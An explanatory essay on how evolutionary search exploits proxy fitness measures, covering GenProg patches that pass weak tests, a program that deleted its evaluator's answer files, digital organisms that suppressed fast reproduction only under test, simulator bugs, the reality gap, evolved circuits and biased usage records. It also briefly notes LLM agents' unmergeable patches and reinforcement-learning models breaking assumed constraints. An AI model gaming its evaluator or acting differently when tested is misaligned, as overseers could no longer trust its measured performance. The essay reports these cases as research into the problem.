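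This does not mean that half of the patches were incorrect in the sense used for GenProg, because a patch can fix a bug completely and still be too badly written to merge. The agents also had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, which human contributors normally have. No evolutionary search had selected these patches, so the result doesn't show how large the gap would be after many generations of selection on the same tests.

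The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. A commenter on *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several generations of models have since replaced. The study is good evidence that passing tests and being ready to merge were different things in 2025, but it doesn't measure the difference for the models of late 2026.

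Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that benchmarks often take their tests from developers' pull requests. A developer writes those tests to check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works equally well. In an evolutionary search, such tests would eliminate good candidates.

### How useless programs get full marks

Lehman and colleagues collected several cases in which GenProg evolved programs that scored well without doing their job. The underlying faults need different remedies, and adding more test inputs would not have fixed any of them.

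A test may check only part of what makes an output correct. When researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave GenProg a faulty sorting program, their tests checked whether the output numbers were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. This program would still have passed if the tests had used a thousand more input lists. A sorted list must also contain the same numbers as the original, and a test that checked for this would have rejected the empty list. The Java function that returned an empty list passed for the same reason.

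A candidate may also be able to alter whatever the evaluator compares it with. In one case, an evolved program deleted the files of correct answers, and every candidate then received a perfect score. The tests had worked until then, and adding more would not have helped if they relied on files that a candidate could delete. The evaluator needed to keep the answers where candidates could not change them and to treat a missing file as a failure.

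Qi and colleagues found a similar fault in the tests GenProg used when repairing the PHP interpreter, which runs code written in the PHP programming language. The script that checked the results was also written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched interpreter. A bad patch could therefore crash the script, and GenProg counted some of these crashes as passes.

The other problem was a poor measure of running time. To stop programs from running endlessly, one project limited the processor time each candidate could use. GenProg evolved programs that slept forever, and these never reached the limit because a sleeping program uses no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them.

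Lehman and colleagues report that in all these cases the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour, but they had to notice the problem first. In the case of the deleted files, the scores looked like a sudden success, and the researchers had to inspect the programs to discover that they were still broken.

### Candidates that behave differently under test

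A test can measure the right thing accurately and still give misleading results if candidates behave differently while being tested. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria, a biologist and computer scientist, encountered this problem while studying digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and compete for space in a computer.

Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster, which let them copy themselves sooner. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to prevent any improvement in copying speed. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent.

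Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually discovered that this happened because the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They seemed not to reproduce in the test, but in the normal environment they reproduced faster than their ancestors.

This required no intention to deceive, because the system deleted mutants that were fast everywhere but kept those that were fast in the normal environment and slow on the test inputs. The mutants it kept then left more offspring than their neighbours. The test was meant to hold speed constant, but it selected for organisms that reacted differently to the two environments.

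Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs from the same distribution as the normal one, so that the inputs no longer distinguished the two. This helped, but speeds still rose. The organisms used the randomness of the inputs to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of appearing slow in the test. If it survived, it could benefit from the task in the normal environment.

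More testing would reduce this problem but not remove it. Suppose a mutant performs the task with probability p each time. It survives one test with probability 1 − p and afterwards gets the benefit a fraction p of the time, so its expected gain is proportional to p(1 − p). This peaks at 0.25, when p is 1/2. If the mutant had to appear slow in ten independent tests, the gain would be proportional to p(1 − p)¹⁰, which peaks at about 0.035, a seventh of the single-test maximum, when p is 1/11. A mutant with this p would perform the task about 9% of the time and have a 39% chance of passing all ten tests.

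Ofria finally succeeded by no longer relying on a separate test. He tracked copying speeds along each line of descent while the organisms lived in the normal environment, and deleted any organism that would have out-reproduced its ancestors. An organism could no longer benefit from copying itself quickly without the system measuring its speed.

### Would better tests solve the problem?

Qi and colleagues tried to counter overfitting by writing more tests. They repaired the faulty scripts, added tests that exposed each incorrect patch, and reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all incorrect. After Qi and colleagues added tests for those as well, GenProg produced no patches.

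That is an improvement, because no patch is usually better than one that quietly removes a security check. But better tests can't select a correct program if the search never produces one. Another system, SPR, could produce correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could produce only three of those patches.

A better search can help even if the tests stay the same. *ARJA* (Yuan and Banzhaf, 2017) changed how an evolutionary repair system stores patches, so that it can recombine the location, type and new code of a change separately. It also made the system favour simpler patches. On the 224 Java bugs, the number with a plausible patch rose from 27 for the Java version of GenProg to 59, and the number with a correct patch rose from five to at least 18. The share of plausibly patched bugs with a known correct fix therefore rose from 19% to only 31%.

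Writing tests by hand is slow, so researchers have also tried generating them automatically. Inputs are easy to generate, but each test also needs the correct output. Test generators usually run the current program and record what it returns. In program repair, that program has a bug, so some of the recorded outputs may be wrong.

Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a function that should add two numbers but subtracts them whenever the first is 10. A generated test with the inputs 5 and 5 would require an output of 10, which is correct. A test with the inputs 10 and 8 would require 2, so only a program that kept the bug would pass. A repair system that required patches to pass every generated test would reject the correct patch.

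They tried two ways to avoid this problem. With the Java version of GenProg, they collected several plausible patches for each bug and chose the one that failed the fewest generated tests. With Nopol, they added generated tests one at a time and discarded any that stopped it from finding a patch quickly. They repeated almost every experiment 30 times with different random choices.

Using the generated tests changed many patches but rarely improved them. For GenProg, 615 of 810 runs ended with a different patch, yet no bug went from an incorrect patch to a correct one. Some bugs went from a correct patch to an incorrect one. For one bug that GenProg had originally fixed, 13 of the 30 runs ended with an incorrect patch because it failed none of the generated tests.

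With the generated tests, Nopol gained one correct patch, which it found in 21 of 30 runs. The buggy program checked whether a number was greater than or equal to zero, when it should have checked whether the number was greater than zero. Nopol's original patch also required the number to be less than zero. No number can meet both conditions, so the code after the check could never run. The new patch instead required that the number not equal zero, which was correct.

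Generated tests can catch a patch that breaks something that used to work, because the old program's output is correct in those cases. They are much less useful when a patch fixes a bug for only some of the inputs it affects, because the old program's output is wrong for all of those inputs. Another option is to evolve the tests alongside the programs, but something still has to supply the correct output.

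If researchers already have a correct program, they can generate tests from it instead. Ye and colleagues did this with the developers' fixes, and their tests caught 274 of 381 patches that earlier researchers had judged to be overfitted. This method is useful for comparing repair systems on bugs that developers have already fixed, but it can't guide the repair of a new bug because no correct version exists yet.

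### Leaving the last check to a person

A plausible patch can be useful even if it is incorrect, as long as a developer reviews it first. Qi and colleagues would not use Kali to fix bugs, but they found that its deletions often identified the exact lines that needed to change. An incomplete patch may also work as a temporary fix. GenProg closed a security hole in PHP by disabling one kind of text replacement. Le Goues and colleagues considered this acceptable in an emergency, since administrators often run systems with some features switched off. They warned, however, that it could do harm elsewhere.

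Bad patches can also waste a developer's time. Xiong and colleagues cite a study in which good patches helped people debug programs correctly, but people given poor patches did worse than people given none.

Review is also slow. Martinez and colleagues spent more than ten full days on their 84 patches, or roughly an hour each, and rated 21 as hard to judge or beyond their expertise. Ye and colleagues mention an experiment that produced more than 66,000 plausible patches. At an hour each, one person would need over 30 years of working time to review them. People can check the few patches a search returns, but they can't score every candidate in every generation.

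An automatic filter could reduce the number of bad patches that reach the reviewer. Xiong and colleagues built one that needs no list of correct outputs. It compares the sequence of statements that a program executes before and after the patch. A good patch should leave that sequence much the same on tests that passed before, and change it on tests that failed. One incorrect patch made a chart program skip its drawing function, but the program still passed because the tests checked only that it didn't crash.

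On 139 patches from earlier repair systems, the filter blocked 56.3% of the incorrect ones and none of the correct ones. If it did equally well on the 72 Java patches that Martinez and colleagues could judge, a reviewer would see all 11 correct patches but only about 27 of the 61 incorrect ones. The share of correct patches would rise from 15% to 29%.

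## What is lost when a simulator stands in for the physical world?

A robot controller that evolved in a simulator often performs worse in the physical world. Researchers in evolutionary robotics call this loss of performance the reality gap. Program repair has less of this problem, because a repaired program runs on a user's computer much as it ran in its tests.

The reality gap is only one part of the proxy gap. Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on ground speed, and some evolved to be tall and fall over. If he had built one, it would have fallen at roughly the speed the simulator predicted, so there would have been almost no reality gap, but it still wouldn't have been able to walk. His swimmers, which drew energy from the simulator's rounding of time into steps, would have gone almost nowhere in real water. More accurate physics would have kept the swimmers from evolving this way, but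 the tall creatures would still have evolved to fall over.

### Sound physics, wrong score

Lehman and colleagues recount that Peter Krcah had trouble with two successive scores when he bred virtual creatures to jump. He first scored each creature on the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still.

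Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so that a motionless tower would gain nothing. Some scores rose almost tenfold. When he watched the creatures, he saw long thin poles with a few large blocks on top. Each one kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and somersaulted, which swung its foot high into the air.

A real pole could do the same, so the simulator did not cause the problem. Both scores would have worked reasonably well for bodies of a fixed size. But the search could change the body, and making it taller raised the scores more easily than making it jump better.

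Sometimes the score is sensible but leaves out a limit that everyone involved took for granted. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as two families of designs that an earlier study had identified as probably optimal. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Nobody had set a maximum thickness, because no optical engineer would have considered such a lens.

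A limit like that is easy to add once somebody has seen the result. An expert's whole sense of what is realistic can be harder to put into a formula. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the layers of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. The evolved layouts scored very well on a standard geological fitness function based on how the waves line up, but an expert rejected them at a glance because they were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks.

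### Wrong physics

In other cases the simulator gives a high score to a physically impossible result. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow cages called buckyballs. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and the search used the energy calculated by this model as the fitness. The search soon reached very low energies by putting all the atoms at the same point.

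The physicists changed the model to prevent this. The next search also found very low energies, this time by breaking a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

An evolutionary search tries arrangements that scientists never would, and a model can be wrong about these even if it is accurate for every arrangement that scientists normally study.

An error can be in any part of the simulator. When Sims evolved jumping creatures, some knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together. This triggered a fault in the collision code that threw them into the air.

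Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator took larger time steps when a robot had fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the steps became so large that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, which gave the robots free energy to vibrate quickly across the floor. The team fixed this by raising the minimum size, changing how the simulator chose its time steps and damping contact with the ground.

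Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but it almost immediately produced solutions that scored nearly perfectly and would have been dangerous to use. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so its value rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot and gave a perfect score.

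Simulator errors can also make a task harder than it really is. In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving a controller for a robot arm when the search began to take five times as long. A change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The search still found a controller that worked, which turned the whole robot by repeatedly whipping the elbow round, an awkward movement that a robot with a working motor wouldn't need.

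These problems also occur in reinforcement learning, which improves a model's behaviour by trial and error. Dharna and colleagues report that models trained this way break constraints that their developers thought the training environment enforced.

### From the simulator to the robot

Even in a simulator without bugs, a simulated robot will differ from a real one. Real sensors give slightly different readings each time, wheels slip, and two robots of the same model are never identical. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks called it "a near certainty" that programs that worked well on simulated robots would completely fail on real ones.

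Results over the next few years were more mixed. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey describe several attempts in *Noise and The Reality Gap*. Controllers that evolved in a crude model of a Lego robot behaved very differently on the real one. Another group's controllers also transferred badly to the Khepera, a small wheeled robot, but recovered after a few more generations of evolution on the robot itself. Controllers from a manufacturer's own simulator worked almost as well on its robot as in simulation.

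The alternative to simulation was to run the whole search on a real robot. One group did this with a Khepera that had to move around without hitting anything. The search took 65 hours, with 100 generations at 39 minutes each.

Some researchers measure the gap between simulator and reality by comparing a controller's fitness score in the simulator with its score on the robot. Others judge how similar the two behaviours look. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, uses a third measure, which is the closest of the three to true fitness. A transfer succeeds by this measure if the controller reliably does its job on the real robot, even if it behaves differently than it did in the simulator.

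### Too little noise and too much

One popular idea was to add random noise to the simulator, so that controllers would have to tolerate imperfect readings. Jakobi and colleagues tested how much noise was needed. They fitted their simulator to measurements of the sensors and motors of a real Khepera, a two-wheeled cylindrical robot 5.8 cm across. Its eight sensors can detect nearby objects or light.

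They evolved neural networks for two tasks. In one, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a small arena without hitting four cardboard cylinders. In the other, it had to drive towards a desk lamp. For each task they did five runs with no noise, five with the amount they had measured on the real robot, and five with double that amount.

A run consisted of 1,000 evaluations, each with two trials of 20 simulated seconds. On a real robot, the trials alone would have taken about 11 hours. In the simulator, a run took about 40 minutes for obstacle avoidance and an hour for light seeking.

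The researchers then loaded the evolved controllers onto the robot. They gave each one a mark out of 10 for how well it behaved in simulation, and another for how closely its behaviour on the robot matched. The averages were:

| Task | Noise in simulator | Behaviour in simulation | Match with real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Avoiding obstacles | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
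| Avoiding obstacles | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Seeking light | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Seeking light | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Seeking light | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The measured amount of noise gave the best results in every column. Without noise, a simulated robot reacts the same way every time it is in the same situation. One controller relied on this by always turning exactly 90 degrees, which let the simulated robot circle the arena forever without hitting anything. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off course and, because its controller ignored the sensors on one side, ran into objects.

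Too much simulated noise can also be harmful, because a controller can come to depend on it and then fail when there is less. This happened to one of the light-seeking controllers. It used a light sensor on each side of the robot, and each sensor drove the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors were only just lit, and their signals were too weak to drive the wheels. In the simulator, the doubled noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold at once, and the robot moved forward. The real robot had too little noise for that, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

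The amount of noise in a simulator also affects which controllers are selected. Jakobi and colleagues found that without noise, the search tended to produce fragile strategies that did extremely well from some starting positions and extremely badly from others. Too much noise could give the same controller very different scores in two identical evaluations, so selection depended more on luck.

The evidence is fairly thin, because each group had only five controllers and the researchers scored them by eye. The light-seeker that needed noise scored 2 out of 10 for its match with the real robot. Without it, its group's average would rise from 5.4 to 6.25, which is above the no-noise group's average but still well below the 7.8 for measured noise. The researchers also point out that the Khepera is easier to simulate than most robots. These 1995 scores show how the wrong amount of noise causes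 failures, but they can't be used to estimate the gap between simulation and reality for robots built today.

### Making the simulator's errors unreliable

Jakobi concluded that the noise had failed because it was always there. A controller can rely on anything that is the same in every trial, including a constant level of noise. He proposed changing the simulator between trials so that a controller couldn't do well every time by relying on something true only in the simulator.

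The method has three steps:

1. Decide which interactions between the robot and its surroundings are enough for the task, and model them. Everything else in the simulator is filler that has no basis in reality.
2. Vary the filler at random from one trial to the next, so widely that a controller has to ignore it to score well every time.
3. Vary the modelled interactions too, but only by about as much as they might be wrong. Controllers then have to tolerate small errors in them.

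The simulator has to vary enough between trials that controllers exploiting its quirks score worse on average than ordinary ones. Suppose a controller that relies on a quirk scores 10 when the quirk is present and 2 when it isn't, while an ordinary controller always scores 7. The exploit averages 8 and wins if the quirk is present in three quarters of the trials, but it averages 6 and loses if the quirk is present in half. The two controllers tie at five eighths.

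Jakobi tried the method on a memory task. A Khepera robot drove along a corridor and passed a light on its left or right. At a T-junction further on, it had to turn towards the side where the light had been.

Jakobi's simulator was very crude, with about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers, and it didn't model the junction properly. The robot's sensors can detect objects only up to about 8 cm away, so almost everywhere in the maze they give the same readings as in an endless straight corridor, which is what Jakobi modelled. Near the junction, where the corridor model no longer worked, he made the sensors' response to the walls vary at random between trials, so a controller could succeed only if it didn't depend on those readings.

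He used a second crude simulator to evolve controllers for a camera-equipped robot that had to tell a triangle from a square and move towards the triangle. In both experiments, the controllers that consistently scored well in simulation also worked very reliably on the real robots.

Jakobi hypothesized that a simulator built this way can be as inaccurate or incomplete as its designer likes. But the more inaccurate it is, the more variation it needs, and with too much variation no controller will learn the task. The designer also has to know which parts to vary, and Jakobi admits that some of the filler is hard to spot because it gets in by accident. The physicists in the carbon project could hardly have varied how their model treated atoms at the same point, because they didn't know it was a problem.

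### Learning where the simulator is wrong

Another approach is to run some of the candidates on the real robot to find the simulator's errors. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes one version, the transferability approach, which leaves the simulator unchanged and steers the search away from behaviour that the simulator gets wrong.

Suppose a team is evolving gaits for a walking robot. The approach works roughly as follows:

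1. The program runs every candidate in the simulator. It records how far the robot walks, along with a short description of the gait, such as how long each foot spends on the ground.
2. The team runs a few of the candidates on the real robot and measures how much each one's behaviour differs from the simulation.
3. A statistical model learns from these comparisons to predict, from the description of a gait, how well it will transfer.
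4. The program gives every candidate two scores, its performance in the simulator and its predicted transfer, and selects for both.
5. As the search reaches new kinds of gait, the team tries some of them on the robot and updates the model.

For example, a hopping gait might cover 12 metres in the simulator but only 3 on the robot, while a shuffling gait covers 7 metres in the simulator and 6 on the robot. The model would then predict poor transfer for gaits that keep the feet off the ground for a long time. If a new hopping gait covered 14 metres in the simulator, it would score high for performance but low for transfer, without anyone testing it on the robot.

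Both scores are necessary because a robot that stands still behaves the same in the simulator and in reality, and so would get a perfect score for transfer. A common way to select on two scores is to keep every candidate that no other candidate beats on both. The new hopping gait would survive under this rule, but so would a good shuffling gait, and the team could choose the shuffling gait at the end.

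The method has an advantage over Jakobi's because nobody needs to know in advance what is wrong with the simulator. However, the model has only a few trials to learn from, and the method protects only against gaits that the simulator overrates. If the simulator wrongly shows a good gait falling over, that gait gets a poor performance score and will probably die out before anyone tries it on the robot.

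Other researchers have used the approach on more complicated robots. Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues applied it to the humanoid robot DARWIN-OP in *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*. They measured how well the robot walked only in simulation and added the predicted transfer as a further goal. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) used the approach to evolve a collection of walking gaits in a single run.

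A robot with a collection of gaits can try another if the first one fails. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot, built by Antoine Cully and colleagues, that does this after it has been damaged. Beforehand, the team used a simulator to evolve the fastest gait for each combination of how much the six feet touched the ground. The team thought it was impossible to walk with no foot touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which the robot lay on its back and walked on its elbows. When a leg broke, the robot tried out gaits from the collection in the real world and took less than two minutes to find one that worked. The simulator only had to provide a good range of gaits, because the robot chose between them using real trials.

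### Evolving on real hardware

Testing every candidate on real hardware removes the simulator's errors. This is practical for electronic circuits because a computer can rewire some chips in a fraction of a second. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit on one such chip, a field-programmable gate array. The chip is a grid of small cells, and software sets what each cell does and which neighbours it connects to.

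The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. A clock to time the signal would have made this simple, but Thompson didn't provide one. He limited the search to 100 cells, each of which reacts in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times too fast to time the tones directly.

Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set up the cells. The computer loaded it onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of two tones in random order and measured the output. The score was the difference between the average output for each tone. With 50 candidates per generation at five seconds each, 5,000 generations took between two and three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

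To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson held the output of one cell after another at a constant value and checked whether the circuit still performed as well. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of those had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit performed much worse when Thompson held one of them constant. Thompson suggests that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

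A simulator that treated the cells as ordinary logic gates would have left out such effects, so the search could not have used them. Jakobi acknowledges the same drawback in his own method, since a controller can't use something in the real world that the designer chose not to model. A search in simulation can therefore miss good designs because the simulator can't represent them.

Real hardware has a disadvantage too, because a design can come to depend on the particular piece used. Lehman and colleagues write that Thompson's circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on peculiarities of that one chip. Thompson, however, reported that the circuit worked perfectly across the range of temperatures the chip had experienced during the search, which varied by about 5°C either way. Outside that range, at 23.5°C and 43°C, the output for one of the tones flickered.

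Thompson also moved the final population to a different part of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its fitness there, but another circuit came within 0.1% of a perfect score. He had not yet tried a second chip, where he expected slight differences in timing and other properties.

### The circuit that became a radio

Paul Layzell's circuits depended much more on their surroundings. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a search for a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Oscillators normally use capacitors to set their timing, but Layzell gave the search only ten transistors and a board of switches to connect them.

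Random networks of transistors rarely oscillate, so at first nearly every candidate would have scored zero. To get the search started, Layzell also rewarded circuits for a strong output, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They had become radio receivers that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The evaluator sampled each circuit's output for only about two thousandths of a second, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

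The radio waves were real, so this wasn't a reality gap. Like Krcah's somersaulting poles, the circuits scored highly for the wrong thing, which can happen in a live evaluation as easily as in a simulator. Thompson had to guard against a similar fault. Under his first formula, small errors in the measuring equipment would have given a little credit to circuits that simply connected the input to the output, and the search would have got stuck on them. He adjusted the formula so that these circuits scored zero.

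A simulator's programmer has to decide in advance which parts of the surroundings a circuit can detect. Before Bird and Layzell's experiment produced a radio, nobody had thought the circuits might use radio waves, so a simulated version of the experiment would not have included them.

Even Layzell's successful circuits could depend on their particular components and surroundings. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Circuits from an earlier experiment stopped working if he unplugged the oscilloscope he was observing them with, because current was flowing to earth through it. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again when he reloaded them, with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order.

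### One device in one room

All of these circuits had passed a test on physical hardware, but some would have failed in the next room. A test on one device in one laboratory is also a proxy if the goal is a circuit that people can use elsewhere. It includes all the physics of that place, but gives no evidence about how the circuit would behave on other chips, at other temperatures or on a bench without a soldering iron. The robot that carries tools around a building site would have the same problem if the team tested only one robot on one site.

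Thompson's remedy was to vary the hardware, much as Jakobi varied the simulator. He proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could run at the same time, so the search would take no longer. He hoped a circuit that worked on all of them would work on any chip of that type, but he had not yet done the experiment.

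Variation between devices can favour designs that a human engineer would overlook. Lehman and colleagues describe physical robots that Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved to drive towards a light. The textbook solution is to steer gently left and right, but many of the robots moved towards the light by spinning. Although spinning looked inefficient, it still worked at high speed and was less sensitive to differences between individual robots.

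A design can also adapt after it has moved. When Thompson transferred his population to the new part of the chip and continued the search, the population recovered perfect performance within 100 generations. At five seconds per candidate, that is about seven hours of testing, compared with more than two weeks for the original search. Each new chip would need its own adaptation, which might be acceptable for a single satellite but not for a million telephones.

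## What can records of past use say about fitness?

A laboratory can test a design only on the devices and in the conditions it has. People use a product in far more places, and records of that use are evidence of what happened there. A search can score candidates on those records without running anything new.

The simplest fitness measure based on past use counts how often people have used a candidate. In the plan for Digital Ecosystems, which breeds combinations of online services, frequent use automatically raises a service's fitness. But people can use something and regret it, and Briscoe notes that user satisfaction would need its own measure. A better score is the share of uses that ended well, if the records include outcomes.

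Either score has an advantage over a description, which may be false, and a test suite, which covers only the situations its writer thought of. But many candidates in an evolutionary search are new and have no record of use.

### New candidates have no record

When a company adds a service to Digital Ecosystems, the network sends copies to connected computers, and each connection has its own probability of passing a copy on. After that, the network copies the sequences that people run and deletes services that stay unused. Early use therefore puts a service on more computers, where more people can use it.

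Briscoe doesn't give exact numbers for how long an unused copy lasts, but suppose it stays for five requests on each computer and can move three times, which gives it 20 chances to be used. If it is the best choice for one request in 20, it has a 36% chance of still being unused after all 20 (0.95²⁰). For a specialist tool that suits one request in 100, the chance is 82%. The system would delete these copies just as it deletes useless ones, and a service with no copies left can never build up a record of use.

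An unpopular service can also hurt the company's later ones. When a copy goes unused, the network weakens the connection that carried it and eventually closes connections that keep failing. The company's next service then reaches fewer users at first, even if it is much better.

Very short records are also a problem, because a service with one success in one use scores higher than a service with 95 successes in 100 uses. A common fix is to start every service with an imaginary record, such as seven successes in ten uses. The first service then scores 8 out of 11, or 73%, and the second scores 102 out of 110, or 93%. The imaginary uses matter less as real ones accumulate.

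This protects users from new services that have done well only by luck. But if the system always picks the service with the highest score, it will never try a lower-scoring new service again and never learn whether its score was too low. To avoid this, the system has to send some requests to services with short records, even when their scores are lower.

### Use leads to more use

A long record can also mislead, because people often choose what others have already chosen. Suppose two equally good services start with one use each, and each new user picks a service with probability equal to its share of past use. The shares eventually settle, but every possible split is equally likely, so half the time one service ends up with more than three quarters of all use. More data would not show that the services are equally good, because each new user tends to reinforce the early lead.

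Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, measured this effect in people. On Music Lab, a website they built, 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song.

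The researchers randomly assigned the people who saw download counts to eight "worlds", each with its own counts starting at zero. They ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group. The songs appeared in random order in the first experiment, and each world listed them by popularity in the second.

All the worlds started out the same, so if a song was a hit in one and a failure in another, the difference came from chance and the influence of earlier participants. The independent group's downloads measured quality, meaning how much a song appealed to these listeners when they chose for themselves.

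In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger when the site sorted songs by popularity.

Better songs were still more popular on average, and Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A search that used popularity as its fitness measure could probably eliminate the worst candidates safely but would be much less reliable at choosing among the rest.

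Part of the reason may be that participants tried so few songs. At least half listened to no more than one, so the download counts could affect whether a song was heard at all. Dividing downloads by listens can reduce this effect. In the first experiment, listeners were more likely to download a song if it had a high average rating, with a correlation of 0.87. A search could similarly divide a service's successful uses by the number of times people tried it. This would not completely remove the influence of the counts, because a high count may also change how people judge what they try.

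Choosing software also differs from choosing a song, because a company usually has a strong reason to check that its payroll service works and can tell when it doesn't. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such independent judgement could help. If enough people ignore popularity and choose the better option, its growing share gives others a reason to choose it, and it may eventually take the lead. In Digital Ecosystems, however, a service could gain an early lead even if every user judged independently, because the network makes a service available to more people after somebody uses it.

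### Records cover only what people chose

Suppose a system has handled 100 easy requests and 100 hard ones. It sent 80 of the easy requests and 20 of the hard ones to service A, and the rest to service B.

| Service | Successes on easy requests | Successes on hard requests | Success rate in the record | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80% | 65% |
| B | 19 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 59% | 72.5% |

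A has the better overall record, but only because it handled more easy requests. B did better on both kinds.

The inverse-propensity estimate corrects for this by giving more weight to outcomes that the system was unlikely to record. It divides each outcome by the probability that the system would choose that service for that request:

estimated success rate = (1/n) Σ yᵢ / pᵢ

Here n is the total number of requests, including those that went to the other service. The sum covers only the requests that the service handled. For each of these, y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and p is the probability that the system would choose the service.

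Each of A's easy successes counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25, and each of its hard successes counts as 1/0.2, or 5. Its estimate is (72 × 1.25 + 8 × 5)/200, which is 65%. The same calculation for B gives (19 × 5 + 40 × 1.25)/200, or 72.5%. Each estimate is the success rate the service would have had if it had handled all 200 requests and succeeded as often on each kind as it did in the record.

The method needs the correct probability of each choice. These probabilities are easy to record when a program chooses at random, but when customers choose for themselves, somebody has to estimate them. The estimates will be wrong if customers had reasons that nobody wrote down, such as knowing that a request was unusually difficult.

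The estimates are also erratic for candidates that the system rarely chose. If it gave a third service 1% of the requests, that service would have handled about two of the 200. Each success would have a weight of 100 and add 50 percentage points to the estimated success rate, so if the service happened to have three successes, the total would be an impossible 150%. Limiting the weights makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the original bias.

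If the system never chose a candidate, there are no outcomes to weight, so the sum is zero however good the candidate may be. This is a serious limitation for evolutionary search, which exists to produce new candidates. Suppose past sequences contained five services, each picked at random from ten alternatives. A given sequence would come up once in 100,000 requests on average, so most of the sequences a search could produce would have no record. The program could combine the records of the individual services instead, but it would have to assume that they work as well together as they did in other sequences.

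A system that always chooses the candidate with the highest score has the same problem, because every alternative has zero probability of being chosen. Choosing at random for, say, 5% of requests provides some evidence about the alternatives, but some users will get worse service.

### Evolving rules to fit the past

Price histories largely avoid this problem. A program can calculate what any trading rule would have earned on any past day, even if nobody used the rule, as long as its trades would have been too small to move the price. But this calculation, called a backtest, is so easy to run that a search can try thousands of rules on the same few years of prices and select one that fits those years by luck.

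Allen and Karjalainen (1999), in *Using genetic algorithms to find technical trading rules*, evolved rules for when to hold the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and when to hold safe government bills instead. A simple rule might be to hold stocks whenever today's price is above its average for the past 50 days. Recombination swapped parts of two rules to make more complicated ones.

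Each search started with 500 random rules and ran for up to 50 generations. A rule's fitness was how much more it would have earned over five years than an investor who held the index, after a cost of 0.25% for each purchase or sale. After every generation, the program tried the best rule on the next two years of prices and saved it if it beat the previous best. The final test used the remaining years, up to 1995.

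The researchers ran 100 searches, ten for each of ten starting periods, and got 89 rules. All 89 had beaten the index in the two-year check, but only 17 beat it in the final test. On average, the rules earned about 2 percentage points a year less than the index. When the researchers repeated the searches with a cost of only 0.1%, the shortfall was still about 1 point.

Some rules fitted the period used to find them too closely. Stocks lost a lot of value in 1929–35 and 1969–75, so searches on those years favoured rules that stayed out of the market. In the decades that followed, these rules held stocks on only about one day in ten. Rules from the first period trailed the index by 3.4 points a year, and rules from the second trailed it by 4.4.

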